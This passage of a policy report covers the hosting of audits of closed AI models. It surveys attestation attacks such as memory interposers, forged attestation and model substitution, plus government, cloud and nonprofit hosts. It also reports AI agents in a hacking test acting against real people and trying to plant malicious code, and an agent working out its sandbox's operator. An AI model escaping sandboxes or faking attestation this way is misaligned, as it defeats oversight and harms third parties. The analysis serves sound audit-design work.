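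Trust in a chip maker is therefore a form of institutional assurance. A manufacturer caught forging reports for one customer would endanger its sales to others. That risk is probably enough of a deterrent for most commercial audits, but it may not be enough between governments. Gloria Z argues that states could have leverage over chip makers, and that a treaty probably could not rely only on manufacturers in one country.

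### Attacks by someone who can open the server

According to the primer, AMD's SEV-SNP is designed for users who trust the cloud company to look after the physical machine but not to run the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines on it. In practice, one company normally does both. The enclave is meant to stop the company's administrators from reading memory through software, but not to stop someone who opens the machine's case.

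Several research teams have shown how cheaply that person can succeed by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory and its processor. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two such attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, with devices that cost between $50 and $1,000. Both worked only on older DDR4 memory.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an October 2025 attack on DDR5, the newer type of memory. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attack works because server enclaves encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can learn secrets by matching patterns. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers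 did not have this weakness. Intel gave up the stronger protection to expand encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, and large AI models need memory on that scale.

Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that the official checks rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign reports for software running outside any enclave. They also defeated GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. According to SecurityWeek, Nvidia's system relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they could present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran a language model's chat program without any protection, and the checks still succeeded.

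If the developer in the running example hosted the audit on such a machine, it could read the auditor's prompts, run the safer version and return the attestation the auditor expected. If a third party hosted the audit on such a machine, the developer's weights would be exposed as well.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another attack, which uses a device built from $159 worth of parts. Server enclaves can verify that memory is encrypted but not that it is current. The device makes the memory discard selected updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Installing it takes a few minutes of physical access to the server, after which the attack runs entirely in software.

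De Meulemeester and colleagues made a rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one on TDX, Intel's current technology. They also read the memory of someone else's virtual machine, although The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they showed this only in TDX's default mode. A stricter optional mode does not prevent the forgery, which is all a dishonest host needs to fake an audit. The attack also affects AMD's enclaves.

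The manufacturers have not promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that Nvidia had acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, so a full repair requires new hardware.

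This leaves a gap in plans for protecting the most dangerous models. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends enclaves for weights that need its two highest levels of security, but requires those enclaves to resist physical attack. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. Some proposals for AI attestation also exclude them. *PAL*M* (2026), which attests to properties of large models, puts memory tampering and GPU swapping out of scope. Schnabl and colleagues instead assumed that memory encryption would stop physical attackers. That assumption now looks weak for Intel and AMD servers, though the team's prototype used Amazon's system.

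### Attacks through software alone

Locks and cameras do not help against a host that can break an enclave using only software. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious cloud host reads and alters the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forges their attestations. It worked every time and required no physical access. *Mior*, published in September 2026, describes a related attack with much the same effect. *SKYFALL*, due to appear at a 2027 security conference, describes how privileged software can recover data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

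Enclaves are supposed to prevent these attacks, but not tampering with the memory slots. AMD gave SKYFALL an official vulnerability number, and manufacturers can often correct such flaws with new firmware. An auditor therefore has to check the firmware version in the attestation as well as the signature. This check protects only against published flaws. If researchers find a way to forge reports in September, an attestation from August becomes weaker evidence, because the host may already have known about the flaw in August.

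### Remedies that depend on knowing the host

An interposer is harder to plant in a guarded building, so one remedy is to check where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators of enclave services have begun to check that their processors are in secure cloud facilities, or to accept only individual processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the hardware's attestation.

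Ordinary attestation identifies software, not a particular server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected real products, including the system that processes WhatsApp users' AI requests.

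All these remedies bring back an organisation that vouches for the machine. That works well if the organisation has no stake in the audit and guards its servers competently, but badly if the developer owns the data centre, because the party under suspicion is then guarding the servers. A government host raises another concern, access compelled by law enforcement, which De Meulemeester and colleagues list with dishonest staff and tampering during delivery among the ways an interposer could get into a server.

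### Who vouches for the code

Attestation also leaves someone to read the measured code and decide whether it is safe. A review of Google's Private AI Compute shows how much work this takes. The system handles AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone, and Google wants users to have the same privacy as if the phone had done the work. Google hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to examine it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project between April and November 2025:

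- 21 days on the overall architecture
- 20 days on the cryptography and attestation between components
- 44 days on other selected components
- 15 days on the public report

The consultants found several problems, including a timing leak that might identify users under certain conditions. They rated the most notable ones as low risk. Google said it was working on fixes, and argued that the timing leak is hard to exploit because many people use the system at once.

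The review excluded the phone apps and the confidential computing platform, which uses AMD's SEV-SNP. Fabricked and Mior compromised SEV-SNP the following year. An outsider who relies on the review for the upper layers must still trust AMD, and Google's use of AMD's product, for the layer below.

The most important finding is that the user's phone relies on Google to check the server's attestation. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software, and a Google key store holds the matching private key. The key store decrypts requests for a server only after another Google system has confirmed that server's attestation. Google also designs and builds the chips that run the model. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a rogue administrator would have great difficulty getting at users' data, but that Google as a whole could expose it if it decided to. They considered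 this unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip can always add a hidden way for data to get out, and they knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had omitted.

This design works well for a phone user who mainly worries about a dishonest employee, but it would do much less for an auditor who suspects the company itself. Google's double-blind pilot had a similar weakness, since Google's own services verified the attestation there too.

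Reviewers can also miss what the measurement leaves out. Gloria Z writes that Trail of Bits, another security firm, found such gaps to be a major source of weaknesses in WhatsApp's system. If a program reads a setting from outside the measured code, the operator may be able to change the program's behaviour without changing the hash. A badly designed procedure for hashing weights could give two different models the same hash. The measurement also identifies one exact version of the code, so each update must be either reviewed again or trusted without review.

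### The identity gap

Even if the hardware is sound and the code has no faults, a matching hash does not show that the loaded file is the model the developer uses. This identity gap lets the developer in the example commit to the safer version from the start, but it can also arise without dishonesty. Developers update models after release, and the product customers use includes standing instructions, filters and sometimes several models that share the work. An audit could hash the instructions along with the model, as Bicakci's design does, but someone would still have to show that the product uses the same combination. Inspectors of telecoms equipment face a similar problem when they try to match reviewed source code to shipped products.

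The developer could publish the hash of every model it puts into service. Google already publishes hashes of the software on Private AI Compute's servers before those servers handle traffic. A public list prevents the developer from giving one hash to the auditor and another to a regulator. But on its own, the list works mainly as a deterrent, because nobody outside the company can recompute the hash of secret weights. A false entry would go undetected until an inspector or a whistleblower obtained the real file.

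In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the released service also runs in enclaves, which makes the hash a technical check. Gloria Z points out that the operator can still start a second virtual machine on the same hardware, with a different model and no monitoring. The first machine's attestation stays valid, and neither machine can detect the other. Customers who demand an attestation with every answer would notice if their requests went to the second machine, but an auditor who checks only the first would not.

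Gloria Z describes two ways to look for such hidden activity. An auditor can send a surprise challenge that requires a quick calculation on the declared weights, and a slow answer suggests that the weights were not in the GPU's memory. The auditor can also record encrypted traffic, choose samples afterwards, and make the operator rerun them in an enclave. The second method would link real customers' answers to a hashed model. So far, researchers have tried such verification on small models, but not on the largest ones in commercial use.

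The auditor could instead compare the audited model with the live service from outside. During the audit, the enclave would also answer some prompts that need not stay secret. After the release, the auditor would send the same prompts to the product as an ordinary customer and compare the two sets of answers statistically. The auditor would then have reference answers known to come from the audited model, which customers of a closed model normally lack.

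The comparison has to allow for legitimate differences caused by the product's instructions, settings and quantization, so a lightly modified substitute might pass. The dishonest provider in *API-TAIL*, which sends only a few requests to the substitute, would be even harder to catch. The test is also weakest on dangerous requests, where it matters most. A safer version would differ from the real model mainly on these requests, but the product's filters may block them before either model can answer. Outsiders also cannot use the method on a model that the developer keeps for its own staff.

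### How quickly weights could leave through permitted outputs

A limit on the volume of output puts a floor under the time that smuggling out a full copy of the weights would take. If a model has *N* parameters stored at *b* bytes each, and the auditor may take out *L* bytes a day, the minimum time in days is

*T* = *N* × *b* / *L*

A model with one trillion parameters is within the range that Pattern Labs and Anthropic gave for the largest models of 2025. At two bytes per parameter, its weights occupy 2 terabytes. A thief might settle for a quantized copy at half a byte per parameter, which would lose some quality but occupy only 0.5 terabytes. The daily limits below are illustrative assumptions, and the calculation assumes the worst case, in which every permitted byte carries part of the weights and nobody notices.

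| Output limit per day | Full copy (2 TB) | Quantized copy (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 655 GB, the activations from 1,000 prompts in the earlier estimate | 3 days | 18 hours |
| 1 GB | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 40 MB, about 10 million tokens of text | 137 years | 34 years |
| 1 MB, enough for many tables of scores | 5,500 years | 1,400 years |

At 1 gigabyte a day, a model would probably be out of date before a thief had a full copy, but the quantized copy would take little more than a year. Ten colluding auditors with separate allowances could get it in less than two months, so the limit has to cover all auditors together and stay in force across audits. At 1 megabyte a day, even a large group of colluding auditors would take too long to copy the model.

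This limit applies only to the auditor's channel, so a host that has broken the enclave can still copy the weights over its own network. The limit also does not prevent theft of things much smaller than the weights, such as a description of the model's architecture, which may fit on a page. An auditor could also use the model's answers to train an imitation, which requires far less data than a copy of the weights. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not prevent extraction through prompts during ordinary use.

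Output limits protect the auditor's secrets even less. A set of 1,000 test prompts of 500 tokens each is about 2 megabytes of plain text, all of which could leave the enclave in two days under the strictest limit in the table. A limit low enough to prevent this would also block most useful results, so the auditor has to depend on a careful review of the code that controls what leaves the enclave.

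## Government institutes as hosts and testers

Even with attestation, somebody must guard the machine and vouch for the code, and a government is an obvious candidate. Several governments already run institutes that test AI models, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The American institute started as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

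A developer takes a much larger risk by giving a government institute its model's weights than by answering the institute's questions, though people tend to call everything these institutes do with a model "testing".

### Ordinary testing, privileged testing and custody

In ordinary testing, an institute sends prompts to a model on the developer's machines and reads the answers, as any customer could. In privileged testing, the model stays with the developer, but the institute gets something customers don't, such as an unreleased version, a version without safety filters, or a view of the model's internals. Under custody, the institute holds a copy of the weights and runs the model itself.

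| Role | Who could swap the model | Who gains a chance to copy the weights | Who could record the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | The developer | Nobody | The developer |
| Privileged testing | The developer | Nobody directly, though internals may reveal part of them | The developer |
| Custody | The developer before delivery, the institute afterwards | The institute, and anyone who breaks into its machines | The institute |

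The UK's AI Security Institute has done a good deal of privileged testing. Its publications include joint tests with the American institute in late 2024 of two unreleased models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 it studied a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that the model might act against its developer's intentions. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) adds that developers treat the institute as a trusted partner and let it switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

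The joint tests of 2024 count as privileged testing for the American institute too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the institute has since made new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders have difficulty judging how these arrangements work in practice. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the most advanced models but did not publish it.

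Much less is on the public record about Singapore's institute. In the enclave pilot of August 2026, it did ordinary testing with extra protection for the prompts. It also belongs to a network of ten institutes that compare their methods, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

None of the three institutes appears to have announced that it holds the weights of a closed model. They can run open models on their own machines, and the UK institute has measured the hacking skills of two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. This gives an institute useful practice in operating a large system, but not in keeping a model's weights secret.

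An institute with its own copy of a model could hash the file on arrival, run every test on that file, and keep the hash to compare with the file behind the released product if an inspector later obtains it. The developer also could not see the test prompts. But the developer would still choose which file to deliver, so custody alone, like attestation, would not show that the tested model is the one behind the released product.

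### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The clearest public case of a closed model running on government machines is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that OpenAI would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. In June, *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) described a plan to install the models and move Venado to a classified network, which researchers from three national laboratories would share. By late August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 was running there. The weights had to be delivered by hand because models can't be downloaded onto a network of this kind.

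The laboratory operates Venado. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In their announcements, the two organisations don't say who can decrypt the weights, whether OpenAI can withdraw them, or what prevents an administrator from making a copy.

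Los Alamos said Venado would support research on subjects including the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. OpenAI kept some influence over the nuclear security work, announcing that it would be subject to "careful and selective review of use cases" and to safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. These safeguards are institutional, and neither organisation has described a technical one that would stop the laboratory from using the model for something OpenAI had not approved.

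The deployment does not seem to have involved an audit. OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory have evaluated models together, but in other projects. They had earlier studied whether OpenAI's models could help someone make a biological weapon, and the laboratory also mentions work on the reasoning abilities of o1. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) also separates the deployment from evaluation work. It describes the model on Venado as a shared research tool and lists a project on how scientists can safely use models that handle images as well as text under another heading.

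The Los Alamos case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes let a government run a copy of its weights. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do the same for an audit, because the laboratory was a prestigious customer, whereas an auditor might publish something embarrassing. OpenAI had also been selling access to o3 since April 2025, so anyone could already find out what the model could do. The model in the running example is unreleased, so a leak would harm its developer more.

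Hardware is another obstacle. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines a CPU and a GPU. An institute without a machine on that scale would have to rent one from a cloud company, whose staff would then have physical access to the weights.

### Why a developer might accept a state host

Unlike most private auditors, a state can offer a developer staff who were investigated before getting clearances, and guarded buildings with isolated networks. Those buildings also help against the physical attacks that enclaves fail to stop.

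The state can also imprison people who leak. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. The UK's National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years in prison for anyone who passes trade secrets to a foreign power.

A government institute also doesn't sell a chatbot, so it gains no customers by copying a developer's methods. And it may know things that private auditors don't. The AI Security Institute argues that state bodies have a special ability to use national security information in their tests. This seems right for weapons, because a tester checking whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear device needs to know the correct answers, which are secret. The tester could not send the questions and answers to a developer's ordinary servers, so the developer would have to send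 the weights to the tester.

Clearances and the threat of prison do not always deter individuals from leaking secrets. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. An American court later sentenced the former CIA programmer who leaked them to 40 years in prison, partly for other crimes, but the tools stayed public. Imprisoning someone who leaked a developer's model weights would likewise not make the weights secret again.

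Criminal law also does little to constrain the state itself, because prosecutors are unlikely to charge officials for using a model in a way that ministers approved.

### Every host adds a copy

RAND's advice to developers in *Securing AI Model Weights* was to gather all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Custody by an outside institute does the opposite. Suppose that each site has the same independent chance *p* of losing the weights to a thief in a given year. With *n* sites, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights is

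*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the developer alone faces a 2% risk each year. Adding one institute raises the risk to about 4%. If all ten members of the international network held copies, the risk across the 11 sites would be about 20%. Real sites aren't equally secure, and a sensible thief would target the weakest, so one careless host could add more risk than several careful ones.

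A host for several developers would also hold several companies' model weights, their most valuable property, in one place. Attackers would have reason to spend more on stealing them all than on stealing any one company's weights, so the host would need better security than the developers it serves.

The problem grows over time because developers release models so often that an institute would need frequent deliveries of new ones to stay useful, and each delivery adds risk. After an audit, the institute can promise to delete its copy, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists. Access through a developer's own machines avoids this drawback because the developer can turn it off.

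Governments could reduce the number of copies of a model by sharing one host. Every government and developer involved would then have to trust the country that ran it.

### What a state wants from a model

An institute may have no product of its own, but its government has many uses for a capable model. The UK government acknowledges that the AI Security Institute's findings feed into its work with national security partners. Sharing findings is a normal part of a public institute's job, but sharing a model's weights could help an intelligence agency break into foreign networks if the model is good at finding security flaws.

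A developer that serves the model through an API can see how much an agency uses it and can cut the agency off. Once the agency has the weights, it can remove the safeguards, train the model further and run it without telling anyone. The developer could require the agency to run the weights only in an enclave that accepts agreed code, but it would then be relying on attestation again.

The American government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 show that one state can have many interests. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it. Two months later, the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies adopt Anthropic's new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government wanted OpenAI to restrict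 its next release, and that a Commerce Department directive had led Anthropic to revoke access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

By the summer the government was reportedly choosing customers as well. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for the partners receiving their most advanced models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

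The government was thus a customer of these companies, a gatekeeper for their products and, in Anthropic's case, an opponent. These roles weaken the claim that a state is neutral because it doesn't compete in the market, though they don't show that American officials would misuse weights left with them for an audit.

CAISSI's independence is in some doubt. Reuters, summarising a report by the news site The Information, said the administration planned in October 2026 to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. A developer that gave its weights to CAISSI would therefore need to trust the White House as well as the institute's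 technical staff.

### The request to withhold models from Britain

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the office that Cairncross leads, and it bears on foreign trust.

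Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, gives the fullest account of the White House request, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) linked the request to officials' concern about cybersecurity after a series of incidents.

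Anthropic had already left the British institute out when it released another model, Mythos 5.1, to a group of American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

The hold lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision.

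Much of this story comes from unnamed officials, and the companies did not comment. But a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and Anthropic's announcement shows that it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

A seventeen-day hold could use up the whole period available for testing before a release. Britain's AI Security Institute had no remedy because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill. Proposals for statutory access would change that, but the institute's own *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

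This could happen without anyone distrusting the British testers, because a third party with power over the developers intervened. The testers' competence and their record with the companies made no difference. Holding a copy of the weights would probably have made the British position worse, since an administration that objects to a foreign institute sending questions to an American server would presumably object more strongly to the weights leaving the country.

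Developers outside the United States would have similar worries about an American host. The Chinese company behind Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes assessed together in July 2026, has little reason to send unreleased weights to a body under White House direction. Private auditors might also hesitate to bring prompts about weapons or hacking to a foreign government's machines, because they would have to assume that the government could read them.

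Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. That position helps when the institute proposes a testing method that many countries can accept, but it also leaves the institute with little leverage when it needs a model from a company in one of the superpowers.

### Security against other states

RAND's five security levels offer a way to judge whether an institute could keep weights safe. Each level corresponds to a type of attacker, and RAND roughly estimated the resources each type would put into a single operation.

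| Level | Attackers it should stop in most cases | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
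| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on their top priorities | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

A host for unreleased models from several leading developers would probably need at least SL4 on RAND's scale of security levels, and arguably SL5. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable, and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. This is a reason to involve the state, because the people who know most about attacks by foreign governments work for governments. But a testing institute may not have the same skills as an intelligence agency. None of the British, American and Singaporean institutes seems to have published an assessment of its own security against RAND's levels.

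The UK institute has disclosed more than the others about its operational security, partly because of a mistake. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its hacking tests used an open internet connection to act against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The behaviour went on for three days before general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then stopped the runs within about an hour, and the institute found no resulting harm.

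The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests, and changed how it designs them. The government's National Cyber Security Centre supported these changes, and the institute could then resume most of its testing.

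The incident apparently put no model weights at risk, because the developers kept them. If an institute held the weights itself, a similar incident could expose them. Over a one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in about four and a half hours, so three days without detection would be more than enough. An agent under test that found a way around the controls might also reach weights held in the same institution. The institute would therefore have to keep them well away from any system with an open connection.

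The institute also looks for its own weaknesses. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (isolated test environments) had identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed part of its research history, despite precautions against this. In July it described using advanced models to search its research platform for configuration errors. These exercises are sensible, and few organisations publish unflattering results. But they provide evidence about a research platform, and little evidence about whether the institute could hold off a foreign intelligence service for a year.

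A classified laboratory such as Los Alamos is presumably much closer to RAND's higher security levels because it has an isolated network and cleared staff. These features also make it an awkward place for an independent audit. The government would decide which auditors could have clearances, and officials would have to approve any results before release. An auditor might have to omit from the public report anything that embarrassed the government or a developer it relied on.

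Custody therefore seems most useful when the test questions are state secrets and the institute and the developer are in the same country. For other audits, privileged testing gives a government most of the evidence it needs without creating another copy of the model to guard. But the developer keeps control of the machine and could still connect the testers to the wrong model.

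## Neutral intermediaries as hosts

Developers and auditors could instead use a host that is independent of both of them and of any government. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for testing private models on private benchmarks, describes the simplest version, in which a third party receives both the model and the test and runs them unencrypted. The developer relies on this host to keep the weights and architecture secret, and the auditor relies on it to keep the questions out of the model's training data.

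Almost any organisation can call itself neutral. Five questions help to test the claim:

- Who pays the host?
- Who can dismiss it?
- What would it gain from a breach?
- What could it lose?
- Who inspects it?

One side may have more reason to trust a host than the other. A host that depends on the developer's business has good reason to guard the weights, but it also has a reason to overlook it if the developer swaps the model.

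| Host | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Gain from a breach | Possible loss | Who inspects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | The developer and its customers | The developer, by moving elsewhere at some cost | A competitor's weights, if the cloud company builds models too | Other customers' trust, and damages | Certification firms that it hires |
| National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service | Mostly the US government's science agency | The agency, by ending the grant | Little | The grant and its reputation | The agency, and anyone who reads its public code |
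| OpenMined, a non-profit broker | Charitable funders, and formerly some technology companies | Either side of a test | Little | Its reputation, which is most of what it has | Anyone who reads its public code |
| A statistical agency's data centre | Taxpayers and users | The legislature | Little | The public's willingness to supply data | Official auditors |

### Commercial clouds

Cloud companies already hold the weights of closed models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to models from Anthropic and other developers through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon keeps each developer's models in a separate account that the developer cannot access. This is better for an auditor than using the developer's own servers, because the developer cannot record the auditor's prompts just by monitoring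 its own machines.

On the same page, AWS promises that Bedrock does not share prompts or answers with developers, but there are exceptions. AWS's data retention documentation describes a setting that lets Bedrock keep this data and share it with the developer, and some models are available only with that setting. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a policy of "zero operator access", meaning that Amazon's staff cannot see customers' data, but adds that Amazon may store or review prompts and answers in limited circumstances. An auditor with secret questions would have to check the terms for the particular model.

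The developer has to trust the cloud company not to copy the weights, and the auditor has to trust it to run the model it says it is running and to keep the prompts secret. Because the cloud company holds the file that its customers use, it could also hash that file and the audited one to confirm that they match, which few other hosts can do. This would close much of the identity gap for a released model, but only for customers who use the model through that cloud.

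The case for cloud companies as neutral hosts is weaker because some of them compete with the developers whose models they host. Amazon, for example, hosts Anthropic's models and also builds its own. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others may be unable to get.

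Amazon's part in the American government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 shows that a host can have mixed interests. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites one source as saying that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised security concerns with senior officials that week. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, adds that Amazon's researchers had reportedly got Fable to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that competing models could find them too.

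Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, committed up to $25 billion more, and owed over half of its record profits in the previous quarter to that stake. Roytburg grants that Amazon may have been genuinely alarmed, but the two analysts quoted on its motives stressed that it also competes with Anthropic. Some reports said Amazon had warned Anthropic first. Nothing suggests Amazon misused its position as a host, since any customer could have rephrased the question. But a developer can't assume that a host with a large stake in its success will always take its side. An auditor has the opposite worry, that the host will favor the developer, because an unfavorable audit of Anthropic would cost Amazon money.

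### Research services for open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers run experiments on the internals of large models without owning the hardware. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University develops NDIF in partnership with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European pilot of a similar service.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers needed NDIF because many lacked the machines or engineering skills to run the more capable open models. In a sample of 184 papers on the internals of language models, about 61% of those published since February 2023 still studied models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test.

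A researcher using NDIF writes an experiment on their own computer, such as recording the activations at layer 16 or changing three of them. The software turns the experiment into a graph, a list of operations with arrows showing which result feeds into which. NDIF inserts these operations into the model's calculation, runs everything on its servers, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Several people can share one running copy of a model because one person's changes don't affect another's experiment. Anthropic's internal tool for similar work, Garçon, runs arbitrary code and therefore needs a separate copy of the model for each user.

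NDIF offers something close to what an auditor of a closed model needs, but it hosts only models whose weights are already public. Its users have to trust the operators to run the right model, keep experiments apart, and not misuse what they submit, but the model's owner has to trust them with very little. NDIF has users work on a copy of the shared parameters so that they can't alter the originals, which protects other users' results but would not keep a closed model's weights secret.

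Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adapt the system to keep parameters secret, and encourage them to offer it. A developer that ran it on its own servers would again be the host. If NDIF hosted the closed model, it would need strict output controls and much stronger security, and the developer would have to trust two universities and their staff. Because NDIF depends on research grants, the developer could recover little in court if the model were stolen.

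### Nonprofits that broker evaluations

OpenMined, which supplied the software for the double-blind pilot, is more a broker than a host. A UK government case study, *OpenMined*, describes how four outside researchers used its system in 2023 to study the recommendation algorithms of LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. Each company installed OpenMined's server on its own cloud account and loaded data into it. The researchers then wrote their code using mock data and received only the results, much as in the 2024 trial.

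Differential privacy added random noise to the results so that nobody could work out whether a particular person was in the data. Each answer uses up part of a "privacy budget", a cap on how much all the answers may reveal in total. The companies set the budget, so they limited how much the researchers could learn.

In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) were enthusiastic about these projects but noted that the companies could approve or refuse every question. They suggested that legislation could require companies to accept important research. Checks to stop a company from deleting logs or switching models were still only possible future features. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks as an early supporter.

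OpenMined also lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter among its early supporters, and its work on secure evaluation now depends on the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The corporate money would matter a good deal if OpenMined held the weights or the prompts. But OpenMined acts as a broker, so both sides mostly need to trust its code, which they can read. Using the system still requires more trust in whoever runs the machine, which was Google in the double-blind pilot.

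Evaluators and the public must trust MLCommons to keep its reserve test prompts from the companies that will be tested on them, some of which are members of the consortium. A leak would inflate those companies' scores, and outsiders might never notice. MLCommons would therefore be a poor choice to guard the prompts from its own members unless someone outside the consortium checks who has read them.

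### Data centres at universities and statistical agencies

Universities and statistical agencies have long let outsiders analyse data but not take it away. The outsiders work in a guarded room or on a remote desktop, often called a data enclave, which is unrelated to the enclave on a chip. The US Census Bureau, for example, runs a network of research data centres with universities. Researchers must get their project approved, pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can bring five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Staff check every table before it leaves, in case the figures identify a person or business.

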